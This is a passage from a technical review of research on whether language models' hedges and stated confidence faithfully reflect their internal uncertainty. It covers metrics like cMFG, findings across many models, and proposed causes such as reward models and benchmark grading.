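
The other eight bins in this example are empty, and the program needs a rule for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes how filling empty bins with 0.5 can lower a faithful model's score. A model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1 leaves six of the ten bins empty, so even if its wording is perfectly faithful, it scores only (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.7.

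That paper and Gani and colleagues both use a revised score, cMFG\*, to avoid the problem. It forms bins with equal numbers of replies, so none is empty, and weights each bin by the width of the confidence range it covers. The score is an average over the range of confidence the model uses. The reinforcement learning paper reports that cMFG and cMFG\* rank the methods it tested in the same order. Their scores still aren't interchangeable, because a perfectly faithful model with a narrow confidence range gets a very different number from each.

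### What uninformative wording earns

A good measure should give a low score to wording that ignores the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues say that cMFG gives 0.5 both to a model that always answers decisively and to one whose decisiveness is random. This is right for the first model, but it holds for the second only if each answer is either fully decisive or not decisive at all.

The calculation is short and doesn't come from any of the papers. It assumes one claim per answer and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is what equal weights for the bins imitate. If the wording always has the same decisiveness d, confidences below d contribute d²/2 to the average gap and confidences above d contribute (1 − d)²/2. The score is therefore

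1 − [d² + (1 − d)²]/2 = 0.5 + d − d².

For wording that varies at random, one averages this expression over the values of d:

| Wording, regardless of confidence | Decisiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always certain | 1 | 0.50 |
| Complete certainty or complete doubt, by coin toss | 0 or 1 | 0.50 |
| Random level | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Always "probably" | 0.689 | 0.71 |
| Always half-certain | 0.5 | 0.75 |

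Wording that carries no information about confidence can thus score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. In 2026, Yona, Geva and Matias still describe 0.5 as the score of wording that is independent of confidence, and they put current models between 0.5 and 0.7. A model could get any score in that range by using the same hedge everywhere. If a new prompt raises a model's cMFG from 0.50 to 0.65, the model may have learned to hedge the answers it is less confident in, or it may have added a mild hedge with a decisiveness of 0.82 to every answer.

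The score can also rank a useless signal above a useful one. If a model's decisiveness rises evenly from 0.8 at zero confidence to 1 at full confidence, its wording ranks all of its answers correctly by confidence but sounds much too sure, and its cMFG is 0.60. A model gets 0.75 if it describes every answer as "about fifty-fifty", even though that wording doesn't distinguish one answer from another.

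cMFG\* values depend on the model's range of confidence. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a model that always sounds certain gets 0.80, and one whose decisiveness is always 0.8 gets 0.90. Gani and colleagues report a cMFG\* of 0.914 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME, a set of mathematics competition problems, using one of their measures of confidence. The model's average decisiveness was 0.974 and its average confidence was 0.943. Because both averages were so close to the maximum, the model could score above 0.9 with hardly any hedging.

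cMFG therefore needs a rank correlation beside it, calculated over individual answers. The constant hedge would then stand out at once, since wording that never changes can't put answers in any order. Yona, Geva and Matias come close to this point when they write that a model that hedges uniformly "provides no signal", but they don't apply it to cMFG.

Some papers do report a correlation, though not to guard against models that hedge every answer equally. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence in 2024 and called the relationship weak. Liu and colleagues report a Spearman correlation for each model, but they calculate it from averages over whole question sets. This shows whether a model hedges more on sets where it is less confident. A model could do that and still, within every set, hedge the answers it is confident in instead of the ones it is unsure of.

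Gani and colleagues' results show why cMFG\* needs to be read alongside a rank correlation, which they calculate for single steps and for whole pieces of reasoning. When they measured confidence by resampling, the average cMFG\* was 0.660 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.674 for QwQ-32B, which seems moderately good. But the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence over whole pieces of reasoning was 0.104, averaged over models, prompts and tasks.

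### Distance, correlation and disagreement

The faithfulness score measures the distance between decisiveness and confidence, while a correlation measures whether decisiveness rises when confidence rises. One can also choose a threshold, call everything above it "sure" and everything below it "unsure", and count the answers on which wording and confidence fall on opposite sides. These are the mismatches in the four-cell table in the first section.

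These measures can give very different impressions of the same answers. Take four answers with intrinsic confidences of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and three invented ways of wording them:

| Wording | Decisiveness of the four answers | Average gap | Rank correlation | Disagreements at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, too assured | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.35 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Same hedge every time | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.20 | undefined | 2 of 4 |
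| Reverse order | 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.30 | −1 | 4 of 4 |

In the first row, decisiveness and confidence correlate perfectly but differ by 0.35 on average. This mismatch is easy to correct, because doubling each decisiveness score and subtracting 1.2 gives the confidence exactly. No such formula exists for the second row, although its average gap is smaller. The third row also has a smaller average gap than the first, even though the model hedges most there when it is most confident.

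The right measure depends on the use. Someone who reads a single answer takes its words at face value, so distance is the right measure because the level of confidence matters. A program that flags the most doubtful tenth of a thousand answers for checking needs only their order. The count of disagreements is easy to explain, but the threshold affects which answers are counted. If "sure" meant 0.9 and above, the first row would still have two disagreements, but on the last two answers instead of the first two.

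Distance also requires the two numbers to share a scale. That is reasonable for resampled answers, where 0.5 means half of them, but less so for other measures of internal confidence. One of the three measures that Gani and colleagues use takes the five most likely tokens at each position and averages the negative logarithms of their probabilities. The average is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other four are then very unlikely. It has no upper limit, so they divide it by 8, a number based on values seen in early experiments, and cap the result at 1. A raw value of 6 becomes a confidence of 0.75. Dividing by 10 would have made it 0.60, and the score for wording with a decisiveness of 0.75 would have dropped from perfect to 0.85. The order of the answers would have stayed the same, apart from those at the cap.

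The choice of confidence measure also affected which model ranked as more faithful. DeepSeek-R1-8B had a higher average cMFG\* than QwQ-32B with this token measure and with one based on the network's activations, but a slightly lower average with resampling.

Correlations also have weaknesses. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by the confidence that goes with them and compared the rankings across question sets. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation was 0.88 when they counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases, but only 0.27 when they left it out. The high value came largely from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences, and the model distinguished much less reliably among the hedges themselves.

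The same limit applies to tests of the judges. A judge that scored every hedge 0.2 too high would correlate with human ratings as well as an accurate judge would, but it would shift every faithfulness score that depends on hedged answers. A judge's average error therefore matters as much as its correlation, at least when the aim is to measure distance.

### Whether confidence survives a paraphrase

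All of these comparisons assume that expressed confidence is fairly stable for a given answer. If slightly rewording the question "how sure are you?" moves it from 90% to 40%, the gap between expressed and intrinsic confidence depends on the prompt as much as on the model. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of five ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence and token probability. They used nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, and 1,000 test questions from each of four factual question sets.

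For stated confidence they kept the answer fixed and asked about it in seven ways. Some versions changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), some asked for "certainty" or "probability" instead of "confidence", and some offered phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". After converting every reply to a number between 0 and 1, they calculated

robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σ SD(i),

where SD(i) is the standard deviation of the confidences for question i across the prompts, and the sum runs over the N questions. A score of 1 means that the prompt made no difference.

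Of the five methods, stated confidence was the most sensitive to the prompt. In one case, GPT-4o gave the name of a children's television series as its answer, and its stated confidence in that answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 depending on the prompt. If the intrinsic confidence were 0.5, both extremes would have a faithfulness of 0.55, even though a user would have reason to trust the answer at 0.95 and reject it at 0.05.

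The comparison between methods isn't quite fair, because Xia and colleagues changed the prompts for stated confidence much more than those for the other four methods. For stated confidence, they changed the format from a percentage to a list of phrases. For the others, they reworded the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Some of the spread in stated confidence may therefore come from the change of format. Users and developers do ask in different formats, though, so this variation still matters when comparing figures from different studies.

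Xia and colleagues also varied the answers while keeping the prompt the same. They argue that confidence should be stable, meaning it hardly changes between answers like "ovary" and "the ovary", and sensitive, meaning it changes when the answer's meaning does. Stated confidence was stable but not sensitive. When they asked the Mistral model for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, its stated confidence was between 0.85 and 0.95 for each of five answers, including drama and reggae. Only token probability and the model's probability that its answer was true did better than random numbers on sensitivity.

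Factual calibration can hide this failure. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and an estimator that set its confidence using only the question's difficulty. Its ECE of 0.01 and AUROC of 0.83 were both very good, although it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. A stated confidence that follows question difficulty could likewise look well calibrated without indicating whether the model would endorse "Bournemouth" or "Norwich".

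The test covers the confidence a model states when asked, but not the hedges it adds unprompted. It also excludes resampling, because it needs several answers for each question and resampling would multiply that number. Resampled answers may also change with the prompt, so a fair comparison should draw them with the exact prompt that produced the wording.

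## How far apart are the two in tested models?

In 2024, Yona and colleagues ran the first direct test of how well models' hedges match their resampled answers. They used only commercial models and two sets of short factual questions, and found a weak relationship between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence. Three later studies cover many more models and tasks and also find a weak link in most cases. Their numbers differ widely because the studies measure different things. None of the three tested a frontier model released in 2026. Two date from that year, but their models came out between 2023 and 2025, so the gap in current assistants may be larger or smaller.

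### Hedges in ordinary answers

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models in 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten sets, which covered trivia, science, mathematics and common sense and included some unanswerable questions. The study used five prompts, one that gave only the task and four that added a short request to express uncertainty, for example as a person would.

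With only the task, the models often didn't hedge at all. Their average decisiveness was close to 1 even when they were very uncertain. The average cMFG over the ten sets ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the model. With the best prompt for each set, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. This table gives the results for eight of the models, with the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence:

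| Model | cMFG, task only | cMFG, best prompt | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.51 | 0.62 | −0.12 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| Tulu-3-70B | 0.37 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

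The best-prompt scores are slightly too favourable, because Liu and colleagues chose the prompt for each set using the same scores they report. Even so, all 16 averages fall between 0.50 and 0.75, a range that wording unrelated to confidence can also produce. The models may have hedged more in general without matching the hedging to their confidence.

The correlations fit this reading. For 14 of the 16 models, they lie between −0.22 and 0.23, and none of these differs reliably from zero. But they are hard to interpret because they compare averages over question sets and prompts. A prompt that makes a model hedge in every answer lowers its decisiveness but may not change its confidence, which alone would weaken the correlation.

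The base version of Llama-3.1-8B has by far the strongest correlation, at 0.65, but one of the lower best-prompt scores. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has one of the two highest scores but a slightly negative correlation. Which of these two models ranks as more faithful therefore depends on the measure used.

A model that always sounds certain should score about 0.5, but some models scored far lower. If each reply contains one claim with confidence v, its faithfulness is at least the smaller of v and 1 − v. Averaged over ten occupied bins, this minimum is 0.25. Yet OLMo-2-7B-Instruct scored 0.08 on a set of mathematical word problems when the prompt contained only the task, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a hallucination-detection test, even with the best prompt. Scores this low suggest that many bins were empty.

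Taken literally, 0.00 would mean that Gemini stated every answer with full certainty and that none of its 20 further responses agreed. It seems more likely to be a measurement artefact. Without HaluEval, Gemini's best-prompt average would rise from 0.61 to 0.67, the highest of the 16 models.

Larger models were only slightly more faithful, if at all. The best-prompt averages for the three tuned Qwen2.5 models rise from 0.59 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.61 at 7 billion and 0.62 at 72 billion. When the prompt contained only the task, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored highest of the three. In the Tulu 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter model did worse than the 8-billion one.

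Tuned models scored higher than their base versions in both pairs that Liu and colleagues tested. They also report that Tulu-3-8B became more faithful at each stage of its tuning. With the best prompt, its score did rise, from 0.52 after training on example dialogues to 0.53 after preference training and 0.55 after reinforcement learning. When the prompt contained only the task, the scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38, so the tuning may have helped the model follow a request to hedge without changing how it words answers by default.

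The wording of the request made little difference on average. Liu and colleagues also tried 12 more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples, step-by-step instructions and promised rewards for faithful wording, on five models and three sets of factual questions. Average scores were 0.56 to 0.60 with the plain request and 0.64 to 0.66 with the best strategy for each model. No strategy worked best in every case, and some lowered the score. For instance, when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered and then revised its answer, its average fell from 0.58 to 0.53.

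### The weak link with factual calibration

Liu and colleagues also checked whether models were more faithful where they were better calibrated to the facts. They measured factual calibration by comparing intrinsic confidence with accuracy, using the ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and its correctness (1 or 0). Lower is better for both.

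For each model, they correlated cMFG with these two errors across question sets and prompts. They describe the correlations as weak to moderate and say most are below 0.25 in absolute value, but in their table only half of the 32 are. Weak correlations aren't surprising, because neither error depends on the wording. It is more surprising that all 16 correlations with the Brier score are positive, from 0.04 to 0.66, which means wording tended to be more faithful where intrinsic confidence was a worse guide to the truth.

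Methods designed for factual calibration had mixed effects on faithfulness. Liu and colleagues tried three of them on four models and four question sets, together with the plain request to hedge. Temperature scaling, which fits one temperature to questions with known answers, raised cMFG in eight of the 16 combinations, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in three. Fact-and-Reflection, a prompt that has the model state facts and reflect before giving its confidence, lowered the scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

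The third method, Shifting Attention to Relevance, gave scores between 0.10 and 0.17. It estimates uncertainty from token probabilities, giving more weight to the tokens that matter to the meaning. Because it measures confidence rather than wording answers, the low scores may come from a change in the confidence estimate. They are weak evidence that the method made the hedges worse.

### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

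Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) asked models to express confidence in numbers instead of hedging words. They tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models (16 base and 14 tuned). The main part of the study uses eight classification tasks, including judging grammar, recognising paraphrases and answering questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. For each item, the model picks an answer from a fixed list and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The study uses at most 200 items from the larger sets.

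The internal measure here is the answer probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the answer it chose. The program calculates it by converting the model's scores for the permitted answers into probabilities. It doesn't need to resample, because these probabilities already show how often each answer would come up.

Across individual items, the correlation between stated confidence and answer probability averaged 0.135, so each accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other (0.135² ≈ 0.018). A correlation this weak is close to useless for deciding which answers to check.

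The correlation rises to 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues average answer probability and stated confidence for each combination of task, model and prompt. Much of that rise comes from pooling base and tuned models. The tuned models had a higher average answer probability (about 0.88, compared with about 0.6 for the base models) and stated higher confidence, so the pooled averages would rise together even if the two measures were unrelated within each group. The correlation was 0.26 among base models alone and −0.005 among tuned models. Many tuned models had both measures bunched near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to correlate.

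For single items, the correlation was no lower in tuned models than in base models, but the tuned models' stated confidence was further from their answer probability and less well calibrated:

| Measure | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated confidence with answer probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated confidence and answer probability | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

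The difference in correlation just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), while the other two differences pass it.

The tuned models' answer probabilities were just as badly calibrated as their stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.286. The base models' answer probabilities had an ECE between 0.12 and 0.14, well below the 0.191 for their stated confidence. A tuned model that reported its answer probability exactly would therefore still be about as overconfident as before.

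Newer versions weren't consistently better. The average correlation rose from 0.057 to 0.126 between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but fell from 0.340 to 0.218 between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The Qwen3 models used a narrower range of confidence scores. In the 14-billion-parameter base models, the standard deviation dropped from 1.23 to 0.71 points on the ten-point scale.

Zhang and colleagues report that the link between stated confidence and answer probabilities tends to be stronger on easier tasks, but the trend isn't statistically reliable across all eight tasks. It becomes reliable only when they exclude Ruin Names, in which the model picks the funniest misspelling of a film or artist's name. Models did badly at this task, yet their stated confidence followed their answer probabilities fairly well.

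Irrelevant remarks weakened the link further. In a test with three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the normal prompt, 0.13 when the prompt began with praise for the model's earlier answers, 0.15 when it began with criticism, and 0.18 with a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. All three kinds of remark also raised the stated confidence. Telling the model to report the probabilities from its final layer made no reliable difference.

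### Stated confidence and semantic entropy

For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy instead of answer probabilities. For each question, they averaged the confidence the model stated in its five sampled answers. If three answers named Bournemouth with a confidence of 8 and two named Norwich with a confidence of 4, the average would be 6.4. They then correlated this average with the entropy, reversing the sign so that a positive correlation means higher stated confidence goes with lower entropy.

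The appendix gives results for ten pairs of base and tuned models, all from the Llama and Mistral families. The averages below are plain means of those results, with the lowest and highest values in brackets:

| Questions | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 (−0.03 to 0.36) | 0.40 (0.15 to 0.59) |

The tuned model had the higher correlation in nine of the ten pairs on each set. On TriviaQA, the correlation is strong enough to be useful for ranking. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the smallest models in the study, reached 0.59. The correlation also depends on the questions, as the same models showed almost none on CoQA, where the answers depend on a passage and the preceding conversation.

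The prompts may have put the base models at a disadvantage. Each prompt contained example answers with confidence scores that Zhang and colleagues had chosen at random from 0 to 10. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, and in these examples confidence was unrelated to the answer. A tuned model is more likely to follow the written instruction and ignore the examples.

Zhang and colleagues also compared answer probabilities and entropy directly, using the base model Qwen2.5-14B on the eight classification tasks with two prompts each. Stated confidence correlated positively with answer probability in 15 of the 16 cases. Its correlation with entropy over the answer options, again with the sign reversed, was negative in 11. They conclude that stated confidence is closer to answer probability than to entropy.

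This comparison isn't like for like, because they also changed how they measured stated confidence. For the comparison with entropy, they asked the model how confident it was in each option separately and averaged the replies. If a model's confidences in four options always add up to 1, as probabilities should, their average is 0.25 whether the model is certain of one option or considers all four equally likely. Even a model that reported its probabilities exactly would show no correlation between this average and entropy, so the result doesn't show that stated confidence fails to follow entropy.

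### Hedges in written reasoning

In June 2026, Gani and colleagues published measurements on large reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their two main models were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on reasoning written by a much larger version of DeepSeek-R1. They tested both on up to 1,000 problems from each of five sets: AIME mathematics problems, graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, expert questions from HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), legal questions from LegalBench, and short stories from MuSR that require several steps of inference. They used five more models for narrower comparisons, including a compressed version of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

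To measure a model's confidence in a single reasoning step, Gani and colleagues kept the problem and all earlier steps fixed and had the model continue ten times from that point. Resampling the whole chain is of little use for this, because the steps come out differently each time. A small model judged whether each continuation was consistent with the original step, and the share of consistent continuations was used as the confidence in that step. They did this for at most 20 steps in each chain.

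The measure shows how stable a step is given everything before it. If an early step contains a wrong assumption, every later step can still be stable because all ten continuations start from that assumption.

They also used two measures that need no resampling. One is the token measure from the previous section. The other weights token probabilities by how strongly a step's activations relate to those of the previous step, and carries over some of the earlier confidence. These are the results on the two sets with the highest and lowest accuracy for QwQ, under a prompt that didn't mention uncertainty:

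| Model and set | Accuracy | Decisiveness | cMFG\*, activations | cMFG\*, tokens | cMFG\*, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 63% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 6% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 87% | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 11% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The models hedged more on HLE, but much less than their accuracy would justify. Their faithfulness scores barely changed, because their internal confidence also stayed high. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, confidence measured by resampling fell only from 0.73 on AIME to 0.65 on HLE. Most of the overconfidence on the hardest questions was therefore already in the models' internal confidence, and more faithful wording would have removed little of it.

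Across all five sets, average cMFG\* was between 0.66 and 0.78 for these two models. The correlations differed much more between the measures. Over whole chains of reasoning, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.631 with the token measure but only 0.104 with resampling. For single steps, it was 0.445 with the token measure, 0.210 with the activation measure and 0.163 with resampling.

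Liu and colleagues found overconfident wording in ordinary answers, but the reasoning more often sounded less certain than the activation and token measures indicated. It sounded less certain in 65% of cases and more certain in 27% with the activation measure, compared with 54% and 31% with the token measure. With resampling, the two directions were almost equally common. These percentages depend on how each measure is scaled, so they don't establish that reasoning models hedge too much.

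To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with versions of the same models trained on long chains of reasoning in mathematics and science. On SuperGPQA, Llama's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 while its activation-based confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Its cMFG\* dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. Qwen changed in the same way, with its cMFG\* falling from 0.88 to 0.64. On AIME, the drops in cMFG\* were smaller, about 0.13 for both models.

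Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making the caution faithful. However, part of the drop may come from how they scored decisiveness. The judge's prompt includes an example in which a pair of questions scores 0.011, so a step such as "Wait, is that right?" could also score close to 0 even though it makes no claim. Reasoning models write many such steps. The comparison also leaves out the resampling measure.

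Other training had the opposite effect. With the token measure, Qwen3-8B scored 0.55 on HLE and 0.59 on LegalBench, mainly because its answers sounded much less certain than the measure indicated. DeepSeek-R1-8B, which has the same base model, scored 0.79 on both. Prompts, including a metacognitive one, barely changed the reasoning models' average scores.

Models can get similar faithfulness scores whether their wording understates or overstates their confidence. In one MuSR story, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard, and the question is where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and wrongly chose the dashboard. Its resampling confidence was 1 and its decisiveness was 0.67, so its wording understated its confidence. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps and correctly chose the cabin. Its confidence was 0.54 and its decisiveness was 0.70, so its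 wording overstated its confidence. The faithfulness scores were 0.67 for QwQ-32B and 0.70 for DeepSeek-R1-8B.

### Why the results differ

The correlations from the three studies cover very different comparisons:

| Study | Expressed confidence | Internal measure | Compared over | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Hedges in answers | Agreement of further responses | Averages for sets and prompts | −0.22 to 0.23 for 14 of 16 models |
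| Zhang and colleagues | Number from 0 to 10 | Answer probability | Single items | 0.135 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Number from 0 to 10 | Answer probability | Averages for tasks, models and prompts | 0.26 base, −0.005 tuned |
| Zhang and colleagues | Number from 0 to 10 | Semantic entropy | Single questions, TriviaQA | 0.19 base, 0.40 tuned |
| Gani and colleagues | Hedges in reasoning | Resampling of steps | Whole chains | 0.104 |
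| Gani and colleagues | Hedges in reasoning | Token probabilities | Whole chains | 0.631 |

Giving a confidence score differs from hedging because a model asked for a score has to state its confidence. This may be why some tuned models did fairly well on TriviaQA when asked for a score, while Liu and colleagues found hardly any hedging when models weren't asked for it. Hedges in a model's reasoning are a separate case because the reader of the final answer may never see them.

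Averaging over a task can make the link between semantic and verbal uncertainty look stronger or weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' classification results, averaging lowers the correlation for tuned models from 0.17 over single items to about zero, and raises it for base models from 0.12 to 0.26. The figures for single items matter more in practice, because a user can't judge from a task average whether to trust a particular answer.

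The choice of internal measure matters at least as much. Gani and colleagues got correlations of 0.104 and 0.631 from the same reasoning. The higher figure isn't necessarily the better estimate, because token probabilities also depend on how many ways there are to phrase the next few words, and hesitant text may allow more phrasings. In that case, part of the correlation would be between two properties of the wording.

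Liu and colleagues used agreement between responses to measure confidence in their main results, because other measures matched the models' decisiveness poorly in early experiments. Choosing the measure that best matches the wording makes models look more faithful, yet they still scored low.

Measures based on repeated answers are the most relevant for a user who wonders whether the model would give the same answer again. On these measures, the link between semantic and verbal uncertainty is close to zero for hedges in reasoning and for stated confidence on CoQA, and it reaches a moderate 0.40 for tuned models that state a number on TriviaQA.

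## Why do the words come apart from the internal uncertainty?

A model's stated confidence can be too high on average and can also fail to rise and fall with its internal confidence. These faults may have different causes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, tuned models stated higher confidence than base models, but the link between stated confidence and answer probability was already weak in the base models. Tuning therefore explains the higher confidence better than it explains the weak link.

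### Rewards for sounding sure

A base model learns to imitate human writing, and people mostly write down answers they already know. An encyclopedia states a city's population without hedging, so a model that imitates it may also state a figure without hedging, even if it never learned the correct one. This is a plausible cause of assertive wording, but there is little evidence for it.

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% with "I believe it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". If raters mark down replies they wouldn't rely on, tuning will teach the model to drop its hedges, including the justified ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports, from earlier work, that raters often prefer confident answers. The reliance figures don't measure preference, though, since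 a reader may value a warning and still not act on the answer.

RLHF usually relies on a reward model, which learns to score replies from people's comparisons of them. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models used with proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, regardless of the quality of the answer. It tested two changes. One added explicit confidence scores to the reward model's training data, so that it could learn when high confidence was justified. The other kept the reward model and adjusted each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards. Both reduced calibration error without much effect on performance. This is causal evidence that the reward affects stated confidence, but it doesn't show how much of any particular assistant's overconfidence comes from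 its reward model.

Benchmarks may add to the pressure. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from abstaining. If a wrong answer cost c points, guessing would pay only when

p − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c/(1 + c),

where p is the chance of being right. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that is 50% likely to be right about Bournemouth would gain nothing on average by guessing. With a penalty of 3 points, it would need to be more than 75% likely to be right.

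*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, however uncertain the model is about the answer. The paper's short review of popular evaluations found that the vast majority use such grading.

This explains guessing better than it explains assertive wording. A grader that checks only for the right city gives "Bournemouth" and "maybe Bournemouth" the same score, so hedging makes no difference unless the grader marks hedged answers as wrong.

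The argument is also mainly theoretical. It names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but doesn't separate them experimentally, as *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the incentive by rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Models therefore respond to this incentive when it is part of their training reward. The experiment didn't measure the influence of public benchmarks, which affect models less directly, through what developers choose to train for.

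### What instruction tuning changes

In August 2026, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on three multiple-choice sets: ARC-Easy (school science), MMLU and CommonsenseQA. They measured the entropy of each model's probabilities over the answer options, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and then asked the model for the probability that its chosen answer was correct. Entropy fell and stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, but by very different amounts. These are four of them, with the base model's value first:

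| Model and set | Accuracy | Entropy over options | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 0.19 → 0.17 | 49.2% → 90.4% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4% → 69.2% | 0.74 → 0.27 | 47.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 0.43 → 0.13 | 59.8% → 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2% → 82.5% | 0.27 → 0.08 | 27.4% → 39.0% |

On ARC-Easy, Llama's stated confidence rose by 41 points while its accuracy stayed the same and its entropy barely changed. On MMLU, Qwen's entropy fell by more than two-thirds while its stated confidence rose by only nine points. Stated confidence therefore doesn't simply follow the change in the model's answer probabilities.

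Greater confidence sometimes improved calibration. The ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, but the ECE of stated confidence fell in six. The base models had often stated too little confidence, so an increase brought it closer to their accuracy. The base version of Llama, for example, stated an average confidence of 49% on ARC-Easy but was right 82% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that imitating written text is enough to make a model overconfident, at least when it has to state its confidence as a number.

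Proskurina and colleagues also checked whether tuned models explain their answers in less varied language. They sampled five explanations per question and found that the explanations overlapped more after tuning in all nine comparisons. On CommonsenseQA, the overlap still increased when they used only questions on which both versions of the model chose the same answer and cut the explanations to equal length. The variety of word pairs within the explanations fell in some comparisons and rose in others. Neither overlap nor word-pair variety changed consistently with calibration, so less varied language doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence.

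Tuned models also normally run inside a chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether the template was responsible for their poorer calibration. They ran six tuned models on MMLU with and without it and compared them with their base versions. The average ECE of the answer probabilities was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the template and 0.22 with it. Most of the increase therefore came from the tuning. Like Proskurina and colleagues, they compared finished models, so they couldn't tell which stage of tuning caused it.

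### A judgement stored after the answer

A model could take its stated confidence directly from the probabilities that produced the answer, or it could judge the answer separately. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigated this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model answered trivia questions in a few words, and a later part of the prompt asked how confident it was. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break directly after the answer can't reflect the later request. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, changing those activations should not change the confidence it states.

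When Kumaran and colleagues added a high-confidence vector at the line break, the reported confidence rose, and when they added a low-confidence vector, it fell. Adding the same vectors one token later had no effect. When they copied the activations at the line break from a question with low reported confidence into one with high reported confidence, the second question's reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.

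Kumaran and colleagues then blocked the model's access to parts of the text. When the token just before the report had no access to the question or the answer, about 10% of reports changed, no more than in a control test. When it had no access to the line break, up to 21% changed. The model seems to evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result at the line break and retrieve it when asked. Most reports didn't change even with the line break blocked, so the model probably uses other routes too. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage as the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

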